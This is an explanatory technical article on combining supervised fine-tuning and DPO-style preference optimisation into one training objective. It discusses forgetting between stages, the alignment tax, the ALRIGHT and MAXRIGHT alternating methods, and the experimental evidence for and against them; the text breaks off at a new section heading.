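# Merging supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation into one training objective

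## The two training stages and how they are usually joined

Developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In SFT, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimisation, it trains on better and worse answers to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the better ones. Developers usually run SFT first and preference optimisation second, which *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes as the standard approach to alignment. Some researchers have tried to combine the two in one run with a merged objective. The benefits and drawbacks of merging depend on what each stage does to the model.

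### What a pretrained model lacks

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given as if it were the opening of a document. If that text is an instruction, the continuation may not be an answer, because instructions on the web are not always followed by answers.

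In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used a French prompt to ask GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story-writing assignments, while InstructGPT, their fine-tuned version of the same model, wrote the story. They chose the prompt to illustrate this difference but did not hand-pick the outputs. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the text would continue on a random web page.

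A pretrained model seems to lack the tendency to answer requests more than the knowledge to do so. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and describes it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The data for SFT are demonstrations: a prompt $x$ with one example answer $y$. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that answer,

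$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the $t$-th token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Some versions divide the sum by the length of the answer.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the next token in the demonstration is "Canberra", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.5. The loss at this token is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. A gradient step raises the raw score of "Canberra" in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability, which is 0.5 for "Sydney" and totals 0.3 for the rest. These changes shrink towards zero as the probability of "Canberra" approaches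 1.

The probability of "Sydney" falls here only because probabilities must sum to one. Nothing in the data marks it as a mistake, and the probability of a good alternative wording would fall in the same way. The loss also weights all tokens equally, so a clumsy phrase in a demonstration counts as much as the fact the answer depends on. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey that writes many training methods in one notation, expresses this weighting as a constant coefficient of 1 on every token's gradient.

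Supervised fine-tuning also has a practical limit. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good demonstrations are expensive to write, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### Preference optimisation

A preference pair records such a comparison as a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Liu and colleagues take their pairs from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. In one pair, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user prefers the longer answer. The pair does not record the reason, which might have been the name, the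 caution or the length.

To get from such choices to something trainable, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

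If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between rewards.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. The SFT model then generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raised the probability of answers that scored well. A penalty kept the model close to its SFT starting point, since a model that drifts far enough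 will produce answers that the reward model overrates. This process takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once (the one in training, a frozen reference, the reward model and a value model that estimates expected reward), plus new answers generated at every step.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a much simpler loss has the same optimum. They start from the RLHF objective: maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the model and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model for this objective has a known form,

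$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward of an answer, which needs only the probabilities from the two models:

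$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The DPO loss puts the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer into the Bradley-Terry model and takes the negative log-probability of the recorded choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

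No separate reward model is necessary, and no sampling during training.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. At the first step the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the chosen answer $e^5$ (about 148) times more probable than under the reference, and the rejected answer $e^5$ times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5 and the loss is 0.31. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift brings the loss down to 0.007, so moving further from the reference can barely reduce it.

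Unlike SFT, DPO directly trains the model against a particular bad answer. The weight on each pair shrinks as the implicit rewards come into the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because a version without it could cause the model to degenerate. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided that the rejected one drops faster.

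DPO in its original form also assumes an SFT stage. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference model whenever one was available. When none was, as in their dialogue experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, they first created one by running SFT on the chosen answers.

### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model this way, starting from the pretrained model Mistral 7B. For SFT, they used about 200,000 dialogues filtered from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues that GPT-3.5-turbo generated. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models and GPT-4's ratings of those answers.

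One of Tunstall and colleagues' test prompts describes a startup that invests $8,000 in software in its first year and half that amount in its second, and asks for the total. After SFT on UltraChat, the model gave the wrong total, $16,000, in a fluent sentence. After DPO on UltraFeedback, it worked out the second year's $4,000 and gave the correct total of $12,000. Tunstall and colleagues say they cherry-picked this prompt, so it illustrates the kind of change but not how common it is.

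The DPO step between the two replies trains on UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, the answer GPT-4 rated highest becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. The frozen SFT model and the copy of it being trained each compute the probability of both answers, and these four numbers go into the loss. Other models wrote the answers, not Zephyr's own SFT model, so the data is off-policy.

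Tunstall and colleagues also tested variants of the pipeline, with one epoch (one pass over the data) for each step. On MT-Bench, a chat test graded from 1 to 10, SFT alone scored 6.64, and SFT followed by DPO scored 7.00. When they replaced DPO with a second round of SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers, the score fell to 6.19, so the gain evidently did not come from imitating good answers. Mistral 7B trained with DPO and no prior SFT scored 4.76. In the sample output, this model answers the question and then keeps printing the chat format's role markers.

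They conclude that SFT must come before DPO, but the experiment is too limited to show this. It covers one base model and one epoch, and if the run used their usual DPO learning rate, the model had little chance of learning a chat format from scratch. DPO's own contribution is also less clear than the MT-Bench figures suggest. On AlpacaEval, the other chat test, the extra epoch of DPO raised the win rate from 85.65% to 86.07%, each with an uncertainty of about 1.2 points. The released model, with three epochs of DPO, did better on both tests, scoring 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval.

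The settings of that released model show how far apart the stages are:

| | SFT stage | DPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 200,000 dialogues (demonstrations) | about 64,000 preference pairs |
| Loss | NLL of the example answer | DPO loss on the pair |
| Starting weights | Mistral 7B | the SFT model |
| Models in memory | one | two (in training, and frozen reference) |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
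| Batch size | 512 | 32 |
| Epochs | one | three |

Two of these rows show why the stages are hard to combine into a single run. The learning rates differ by a factor of 40, but a merged run normally uses only one. A run that starts from the raw model also has no SFT model to serve as the reference, so it must use a different reference or none.

The stages also overlap in what they teach. Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters took on contested topics such as immigration. SFT set these stances, often very early in the run. Preference optimisation on UltraFeedback then changed them little. With DPO, no stance on the three topics they tabulate shifted by more than 0.13 in probability. They attribute this to the data, in which chosen and rejected answers tend to express nearly the same values. Preference optimisation could change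 the stances when they used synthetic pairs whose answers differed in values. A later stage can also damage what an earlier one taught, which researchers call forgetting.

### Four things called "merging"

Papers use the word for procedures that have little in common beyond the aim.

1. One summed loss. Every update minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$, usually on the same preference pair, with the chosen answer doubling as the demonstration. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) has this form. InstructGPT contained an early relative: Ouyang and colleagues added a term for the likelihood of pretraining text to their PPO objective, which reversed much of the decline that PPO had caused on public language benchmarks.
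2. One loss that covers both kinds of data. Here there is no sum. Unified Fine-Tuning (UFT), for instance, treats a demonstration as an answer with the top score, so that demonstrations and scored answers go through the same formula.
3. One run that alternates losses. Both losses stay as they are, and the run switches between batches of demonstrations and batches of preference pairs. The main setting is $w$, the share of DPO in the mix.
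4. Separate runs whose weights are combined. Developers train one copy of the model on demonstrations and another on preferences, then average the weights or add up the changes. Often each copy is only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights on top of a fixed model.

Summing the two losses, using one shared loss and alternating between the two kinds of training all count as merged objectives, because both training signals update the same weights during the same run. Combining the weights of separate runs afterwards does not count, because each run has its own data, loss and learning rate, and neither run's updates depend on the other run.

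### Datasets and tests

Much of this research uses UltraChat and UltraFeedback, whose text and ratings come from AI models. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, has human judgements instead. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers talked with language models and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues used a version with 170,000 dialogues.

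Six tests account for most of the published comparisons:

- AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to a baseline model's answer, on 805 mostly helpfulness-related prompts.
- MT-Bench measures chat quality over two turns, with GPT-4 grading each reply from 1 to 10.
- IFEval measures obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.
- GSM8K measures multi-step arithmetic on grade-school word problems.
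- MMLU measures knowledge through multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions; Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions in 38 categories for it.

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores reflect the biases of their judge, GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favours long answers and models trained on its output. GPT-4 also produced UltraFeedback's ratings. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate reduces the length bias. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and uses it to remove the effect of length. This raised the correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. Zephyr's 90.60% win rate comes from the older version of AlpacaEval,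 which lacks this correction, so it is not comparable with length-controlled win rates.

TruthfulQA scores need more care because the name covers several measurements, of which *No One Size Fits All* (2026) lists three. In MC1, the given option with the highest log-probability counts as the model's choice. In MC2, the score is the share of probability the model assigns to the true options. The model writes an answer only in the generation mode, and a judge then assesses it. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate written answers, whereas Zephyr's score of 57.44 comes from a leaderboard that runs TruthfulQA as multiple choice. SFT and DPO both act directly on the probabilities of given answers, so either could raise an MC1 or MC2 score without making the model's written answers more truthful.

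## Forgetting between the stages, and mixing or alternating the two losses

The main argument for merging is that the second stage of a sequential pipeline overwrites part of what the model learned in the first. Once DPO begins, training no longer includes demonstrations. An update that improves how the model handles a preference pair can also change its answers to the earlier prompts, because both depend on the same weights. Training on both losses throughout would correct this damage as it occurs.

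### The alignment tax

In an early case, InstructGPT, PPO training made labellers prefer the model's outputs more but left it worse than GPT-3 on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

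Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary pretraining text into the PPO stage. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $y$ is an answer sampled from the model, $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\rho$ sets how much that text counts. The first bracket is the usual RLHF objective. The last term is the NLL loss with its sign reversed. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives plain PPO.

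Ouyang and colleagues compared this with the simpler option of raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. On SQuAD and DROP, they found a value of $\rho$ that reversed the decline with little loss of reward. Raising $\beta$ lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results. Even with the mixture, PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

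This is a precedent for merging SFT and preference optimisation, but it does not test the merger. The abilities that PPO weakened came from pretraining, and Ouyang and colleagues measured the decline relative to GPT-3 rather than the SFT model.

### A proof that two stages can fall short

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, apply the argument directly to SFT and DPO. They measure a model by how far it falls short of the best possible compromise between the two losses:

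$$G_w(\theta) = w f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-w) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\big[w f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta') + (1-w) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\big].$$

Here $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on DPO. A gap of zero means no other setting of the weights does better at that trade-off.

Their lower bound concerns a run of $T$ DPO steps followed by $T$ SFT steps. They show that there are datasets for which the expected gap stays above a fixed positive number however large $T$ becomes, so more training does not help. The theorem applies to a simplified model in which every answer has a fixed list of features $\phi_{y,x}$, training changes only the weights $\theta$ on those features, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

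$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y,x})}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta^\top\phi_{y',x})}.$$

This matches a language model in which only the output layer is trainable, not full fine-tuning or LoRA, which also change the features. Fernando and colleagues think the result is still informative in those cases.

The proof needs only one weight, one preference pair and one demonstration. The pair and the demonstration have different prompts, each with two possible answers. The features are such that lowering $\theta$ favours the chosen answer of the pair, while raising it favours the demonstration. The losses are

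$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

With equal weights, the best compromise is $\theta = -5$, where both losses are about 2.58. Training starts at $\theta = 0$. A long DPO phase pushes $\theta$ below −10, with steps that shrink as the DPO loss approaches zero. SFT then starts far from its own optimum, so its steps are close to full size for most of the way back. In the same number of steps, it moves $\theta$ back at least as far as DPO moved it, so $\theta$ ends at 0 or higher. At 0, the SFT loss is 0.69 and the DPO loss is 5.01. Their average, 2.85, is 0.27 worse than the best compromise, and the gap widens as $\theta$ rises above 0. (Fernando and colleagues report a gap of 0.257, but their formulas give 0.271.)

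Fernando and colleagues built this conflict on purpose, and real data may contain much less of it. To look for signs of it in their two experimental datasets, they matched each DPO prompt with its most similar SFT prompt. The matches were loose, with cosine similarities of roughly 0.57 to 0.78, and seemed to reflect sentence structure more than meaning. Some fairly similar prompts had very different answers, which might indicate a conflict. They accept that this evidence is less conclusive than the constructed example.

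A larger complication is that the theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, while the standard pipeline runs SFT first. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the standard order to training stability and better overall performance. The theorem's order applies when a developer fine-tunes a finished chat model on new demonstrations. Earlier research had found that such fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the developer intends no harm.

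Fernando and colleagues do not prove a bound for the standard order, but a short calculation with the same one-weight model suggests that the problem remains. Suppose SFT goes first and raises $\theta$ from 0 to a large value $A$. The SFT model becomes the reference, so the DPO loss starts at log 2, as the SFT loss did. With $\beta = 1$ and the same step sizes, DPO reverses SFT's updates one by one. After $T$ steps, $\theta$ is back at 0 and the demonstration again has a probability of one half. A value near $A/2$ would have made both losses small. With equal weights on the two losses, the gap approaches half of log 2, or about 0.35.

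In both orders, though, the damage depends on running the second stage as long as the first. In the original example, $\theta$ passes through −5 as SFT increases it, and stopping there would give the best compromise. Real pipelines restrain the second stage. Zephyr's DPO learning rate, for example, was one fortieth of its SFT learning rate. The theorem therefore shows that a long second stage can do lasting damage, but not whether a well-tuned one does. Stopping early may not be enough when a model has many weights, because the route from one optimum to the other need not pass near a good compromise. In a two-weight illustration by Fernando and colleagues, some settings of the weights suit both losses, but sequential training misses them.

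### Three ways to train on both losses

The most direct alternative is to minimise the weighted sum $w f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-w) f_{\text{SFT}}$ at every step, a method Fernando and colleagues call Mix. Each update uses a batch of demonstrations for the SFT loss and a batch of preference pairs for the DPO loss. The two batches can come from unrelated datasets, whereas many other single-stage methods need one dataset that serves both purposes. The drawback is that Mix uses more computing resources, because standard software computes gradients by keeping a record of every operation behind a loss, and Mix needs two such records where SFT or DPO needs one.

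ALRIGHT ("alternating supervised fine-tuning and human preference alignment") avoids this by using one loss at a time. At each step, it makes a DPO update on a batch of preference pairs with probability $w$, and otherwise makes an SFT update on a batch of demonstrations. Averaged over the random draws, the update equals the gradient of the weighted sum, so ALRIGHT optimises the same trade-off as Mix, but with noisier updates.

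That average is the core of the convergence proof. In the softmax model both losses are convex, meaning that they have no local minima in which training could get stuck. If the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the expected gap after $T$ steps is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log T}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

This quantity is about 0.092 after 10,000 steps and 0.014 after a million, so training for a hundred times as many steps cuts the bound by a factor of almost seven. The guarantee holds for any data and any $w$, while the sequential method fails only on some data. The guarantee covers only the simplified model, because a full neural network's losses are not convex.

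MAXRIGHT replaces the random draw with a comparison. At each step it computes

$$w\big(f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - f^*_{\text{DPO}}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-w)\big(f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - f^*_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

on fresh batches and updates whichever loss gives the larger number. The starred values are the lowest that each loss reaches when a model trains on it alone. Subtracting them matters because the raw losses are not comparable. Text is never fully predictable, so a high SFT loss may already be close to its minimum. But finding these values takes two extra training runs, which a developer can reuse for every choice of $w$.

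Computing both losses at every step would bring back some of Mix's computation, so in practice MAXRIGHT does it only every $k$ steps and uses stored values in between. Suppose a full evaluation gives weighted gaps of 0.30 for DPO and 0.20 for SFT. The program makes a DPO update. At the next step the stored gaps are still 0.30 and 0.20, so it makes another DPO update, and the loss on that new batch gives a DPO gap of, say, 0.18, which replaces the 0.30. SFT now has the larger stored gap and gets the next update, even though its 0.20 is two steps out of date. Fernando and colleagues prove no convergence rate for MAXRIGHT.

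They tried several values of $k$ with Pythia-1B, a small open model. At $k = 1$ the run stayed close to the intended trade-off but took much longer. At $k = 1000$ it swung back and forth between the two losses and ended far from a good compromise. They used $k = 10$ in the main experiments.

### The experiments on Pythia and Llama

Fernando and colleagues took their demonstrations from Alpaca-GPT4, in which GPT-4 answers a wide range of instructions, and their preference pairs from a version of HH-RLHF. They trained LoRA adapters instead of the full models, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for both losses:

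| | Pythia-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Preference pairs | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Batch size, SFT and DPO | 24 and 8 | 16 and 4 |
| LoRA rank | 32 | 16 |
| Total epochs | 6 | 4 |
| Order of the sequential baseline | both orders | SFT, then DPO |

On Pythia-1B, the final stage had the stronger effect on the sequential models. With DPO first, they ended up biased towards the SFT loss, even after five epochs of DPO and only one of SFT. When SFT came first, they had a better DPO loss than the alternating methods, which matched or beat them on the SFT loss. Fernando and colleagues also computed each model's distance from the "ideal point", a hypothetical model that minimises both losses at once. In the experiment with DPO first, MAXRIGHT came closest at every value of $w$.

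These results fit the forgetting argument, but they measure only the training losses. The Llama-3-8B experiment tests whether the answers also improve. Its baseline follows the standard order of SFT then DPO, with three epochs of SFT and one of DPO, two of each, or one of SFT and three of DPO. Fernando and colleagues pair these schedules with $w = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75, respectively.

| | Win rate (%) | | | MMLU (%) | | |
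|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sequential | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 | 73.18 | 72.80 | 72.68 |
| Mix | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 | 73.45 | 73.40 | 72.29 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 | 74.66 | 72.65 | 75.50 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 | 72.35 | 73.42 | 74.24 |

The methods differ little in their MMLU knowledge scores. ALRIGHT is slightly behind the sequential baseline at $w = 0.5$ and MAXRIGHT is behind it at $w = 0.25$, although Fernando and colleagues describe both methods as consistently ahead. The largest gain is 2.8 points, and the table has no error bars. As $w$ rises, MAXRIGHT's score goes up, Mix's and the sequential baseline's go down, and ALRIGHT's falls and then recovers.

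The differences in win rate are far larger, between 18 and 31 points, but the reference answers are often short and sometimes poor. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answer to a prompt from the HH-RLHF test set with the answer that the dataset marks as chosen. For a question about teaching children to cooperate, the chosen answer recommends rewarding cooperation, punishing its absence and creating "a hierarchy of status".

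Sample outputs suggest that the judge responded to length and style. When a user asks what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model replies, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." Mix produces a numbered list of ten items, and ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT each write a full paragraph. The sequential model has picked up the casual style of HH-RLHF, while the others still write like GPT-4 in the Alpaca data. GPT-4 judges are known to favour longer answers and GPT-4's own style, and Fernando and colleagues mention no correction for length. Their win rate probably reflects how much of the SFT style survived at least as much as how well the model learned the preferences.

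On that reading, the table is decent evidence that DPO on HH-RLHF displaces a style learned from Alpaca-GPT4. A row for SFT alone would strengthen that evidence by showing how far the win rate fell once DPO began. The sequential win rates also don't decline steadily as DPO takes up more of the training, since the model with two epochs of each did best.

The comparison was also uneven because Fernando and colleagues gave Mix, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT a stopping rule, based on the best trade-offs from an earlier ALRIGHT run, but gave the sequential method none. The joint runs could end at a good compromise, while the sequential run continued to its last epoch. Since the damage in the theorem comes from a second stage that runs too long, a fair baseline would have had its own stopping rule and perhaps a lower learning rate for DPO.

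Alternating the two losses was faster than summing them and used less of the GPU. Mix, which sums them, took up to 53% longer than the sequential runs on Pythia-1B and up to 58% longer on Llama-3-8B. It also raised GPU utilisation by up to 37% and 7% respectively. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, which alternate, added very little to either measure and sometimes finished sooner than the sequential runs. These percentages compare single training runs, so they seem to leave out the preparation. On Llama-3-8B, the DPO loss needed a reference model, which came from four epochs of SFT on Alpaca-GPT4. MAXRIGHT also needed the two runs for its starred values. A developer who uses either method instead of Mix saves time on the joint run but still has to do SFT first, unless a suitable reference model already exists.

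### Whether the KL penalty already prevents forgetting

Defenders of the sequential pipeline can answer that preference optimisation already guards against forgetting because it penalises moving away from the SFT model, explicitly in RLHF and implicitly in DPO. If the penalty is strong enough, the model should stay close to what SFT taught it.

Fernando and colleagues reply that the penalty applies to the wrong prompts. In DPO, it measures change only on the preference data, so a model can stay close to its reference on HH-RLHF conversations while its answers to Alpaca instructions shift. Their experiments don't test this by varying $\beta$. The InstructGPT results are consistent with this explanation, since strengthening the penalty reduced reward more than mixing in old data did and restored less of the lost performance. In the reversed one-weight example, DPO also undoes all of SFT even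 though the SFT model is its reference.

The penalty may still help, and SFT has no equivalent. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting when developers adapt instruction-tuned models to new domains, compares SFT with DPO under controlled conditions and finds consistent qualitative differences. It describes DPO as constraining its updates implicitly through the reference model, whereas SFT directly imitates the answers it receives. It also cautions that the two methods use differently structured data, so the loss function is not the only possible cause of the differences.

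Industrial experience supports the idea that SFT is the more destructive stage. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual learning in large models, found that using plain SFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning could quickly degrade its general abilities, and that DPO was much more robust. It therefore replaced the separate SFT stage with two successive DPO stages, and added supervised training on instruction-following and output format for the tasks that needed it.

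If this holds generally, the order in Fernando and colleagues' theorem, DPO then SFT, risks more forgetting than SFT then DPO, because it ends with the method that causes more of it. That would weaken the case for merging in a standard pipeline, where DPO comes last, and strengthen it for developers who keep adding demonstrations to a model that has already been through preference optimisation.

### Replaying earlier data

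A second answer is to keep the stages but mix some data from an earlier stage into the later one, which is called replay. A developer running DPO after SFT could use demonstrations for every tenth batch. PPO-ptx replays pretraining text.

Anyone who adds replay to the DPO stage has accepted much of the argument for merging. A DPO stage in which one batch in ten is SFT is the same as ALRIGHT with $w = 0.9$, except that it starts from an SFT model and follows a fixed schedule instead of random draws. The practical disagreement is then about how much old data the second stage needs and whether a separate first stage is still worth having. Fernando and colleagues did not compare against SFT followed by DPO with replay, so their results cannot settle this.

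Replay does not always prevent forgetting, either. In the Thomson project, plain SFT damaged general abilities even though the supervised data were broad and included generic replay data. The report presents this as an observation about its own setting and gives no figures for how much replay the developers used. Mixing or alternating losses could have the same problem, because it also depends on the old examples representing everything the model should retain.

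### How forgetting depends on the preferences

Both the theorem and the Llama experiment involve two datasets that pull the model in different directions. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) varied the relationship between the training goals. They ran two DPO stages in a row on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different kind of preference, and tried both orders on four datasets. The preferences were harmlessness and helpfulness for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, verbosity and coherence for HelpSteer2, and instruction-following and honesty for UltraFeedback.

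Their accuracy figure is the share of held-out pairs on which training increased the original model's preference for the chosen answer. The neutral baseline is 50%.

| Dataset | First goal, then second | Second goal before its own stage (%) | First goal after stage 1 (%) | First goal after stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, then helpful | 38.1 | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, then harmless | 41.1 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
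| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, then coherence | 51.2 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, then verbosity | 45.3 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, then helpful | 51.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, then harmless | 73.5 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | instructions, then honesty | 84.3 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, then instructions | 85.8 | 82.4 | 84.1 |

Accuracy on the first goal fell in five of the eight sequences and rose in three. It stayed above the neutral 50% even on HH-RLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. On UltraFeedback, the second stage improved accuracy on the first goal. Training on instruction-following alone had already brought honesty to 84.3%, so the two goals overlap heavily and there was little to overwrite.

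The strength of the first goal's signal also mattered. Many harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which makes the preference easy to learn, and later helpfulness training did not weaken it. The weaker helpfulness preference in the same dataset fell by almost 10 points when harmlessness came second, yet the average reward margin for helpfulness, which measures the size of the preference, nearly doubled. Forgetting can be missed when only an average is reported, because large gains on a few pairs can raise it while many others get worse.

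Bhandari and colleagues also looked at individual pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved, and those the model had previously ranked most confidently declined the most. On UltraFeedback, about 80% of the pairs improved, and those ranked most confidently gained the most.

Bhandari and colleagues then checked whether the second stage pushes directly against the first by comparing its gradient, during that stage, with the gradient of the first goal. A cosine of −1 would mean direct opposition. All eight average cosines lay between −0.007 and +0.028, so the two gradients were close to perpendicular, even in the runs with clear forgetting. They conclude that indirect drift is a more likely cause than direct conflict. The evidence for this is thin because the adapters have about 84 million parameters, and two noisy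 gradients in a space that large will be nearly perpendicular by default. Bhandari and colleagues call the finding suggestive and note that it covers only the LoRA weights and one fixed batch of earlier data.

The study has other limits as evidence about merging. It uses one 8-billion-parameter model, lists a single random seed, and has no joint-training baseline. It also follows DPO with more DPO, so it does not measure how DPO affects what a model learned in SFT. On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness to 38.1% before any second stage began. A merged run on those two goals would face the same conflict from its first step, and might reach a better compromise without removing the conflict.

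Still, the pattern bears on how far the Llama results of Fernando and colleagues generalise. GPT-4's long, organised answers in Alpaca-GPT4 differ sharply in style from the brief conversational replies in HH-RLHF, so this pairing is probably close to the worst case for a sequential pipeline. UltraChat and UltraFeedback, which Zephyr used, both consist largely of polished answers from AI models, so DPO on UltraFeedback should displace less of what SFT on UltraChat taught. Bhandari and colleagues cite a large 2025 study by Harmon and colleagues, which likewise found that forgetting after post-training is often moderate and depends on the task.

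## Adding an imitation term to a preference loss

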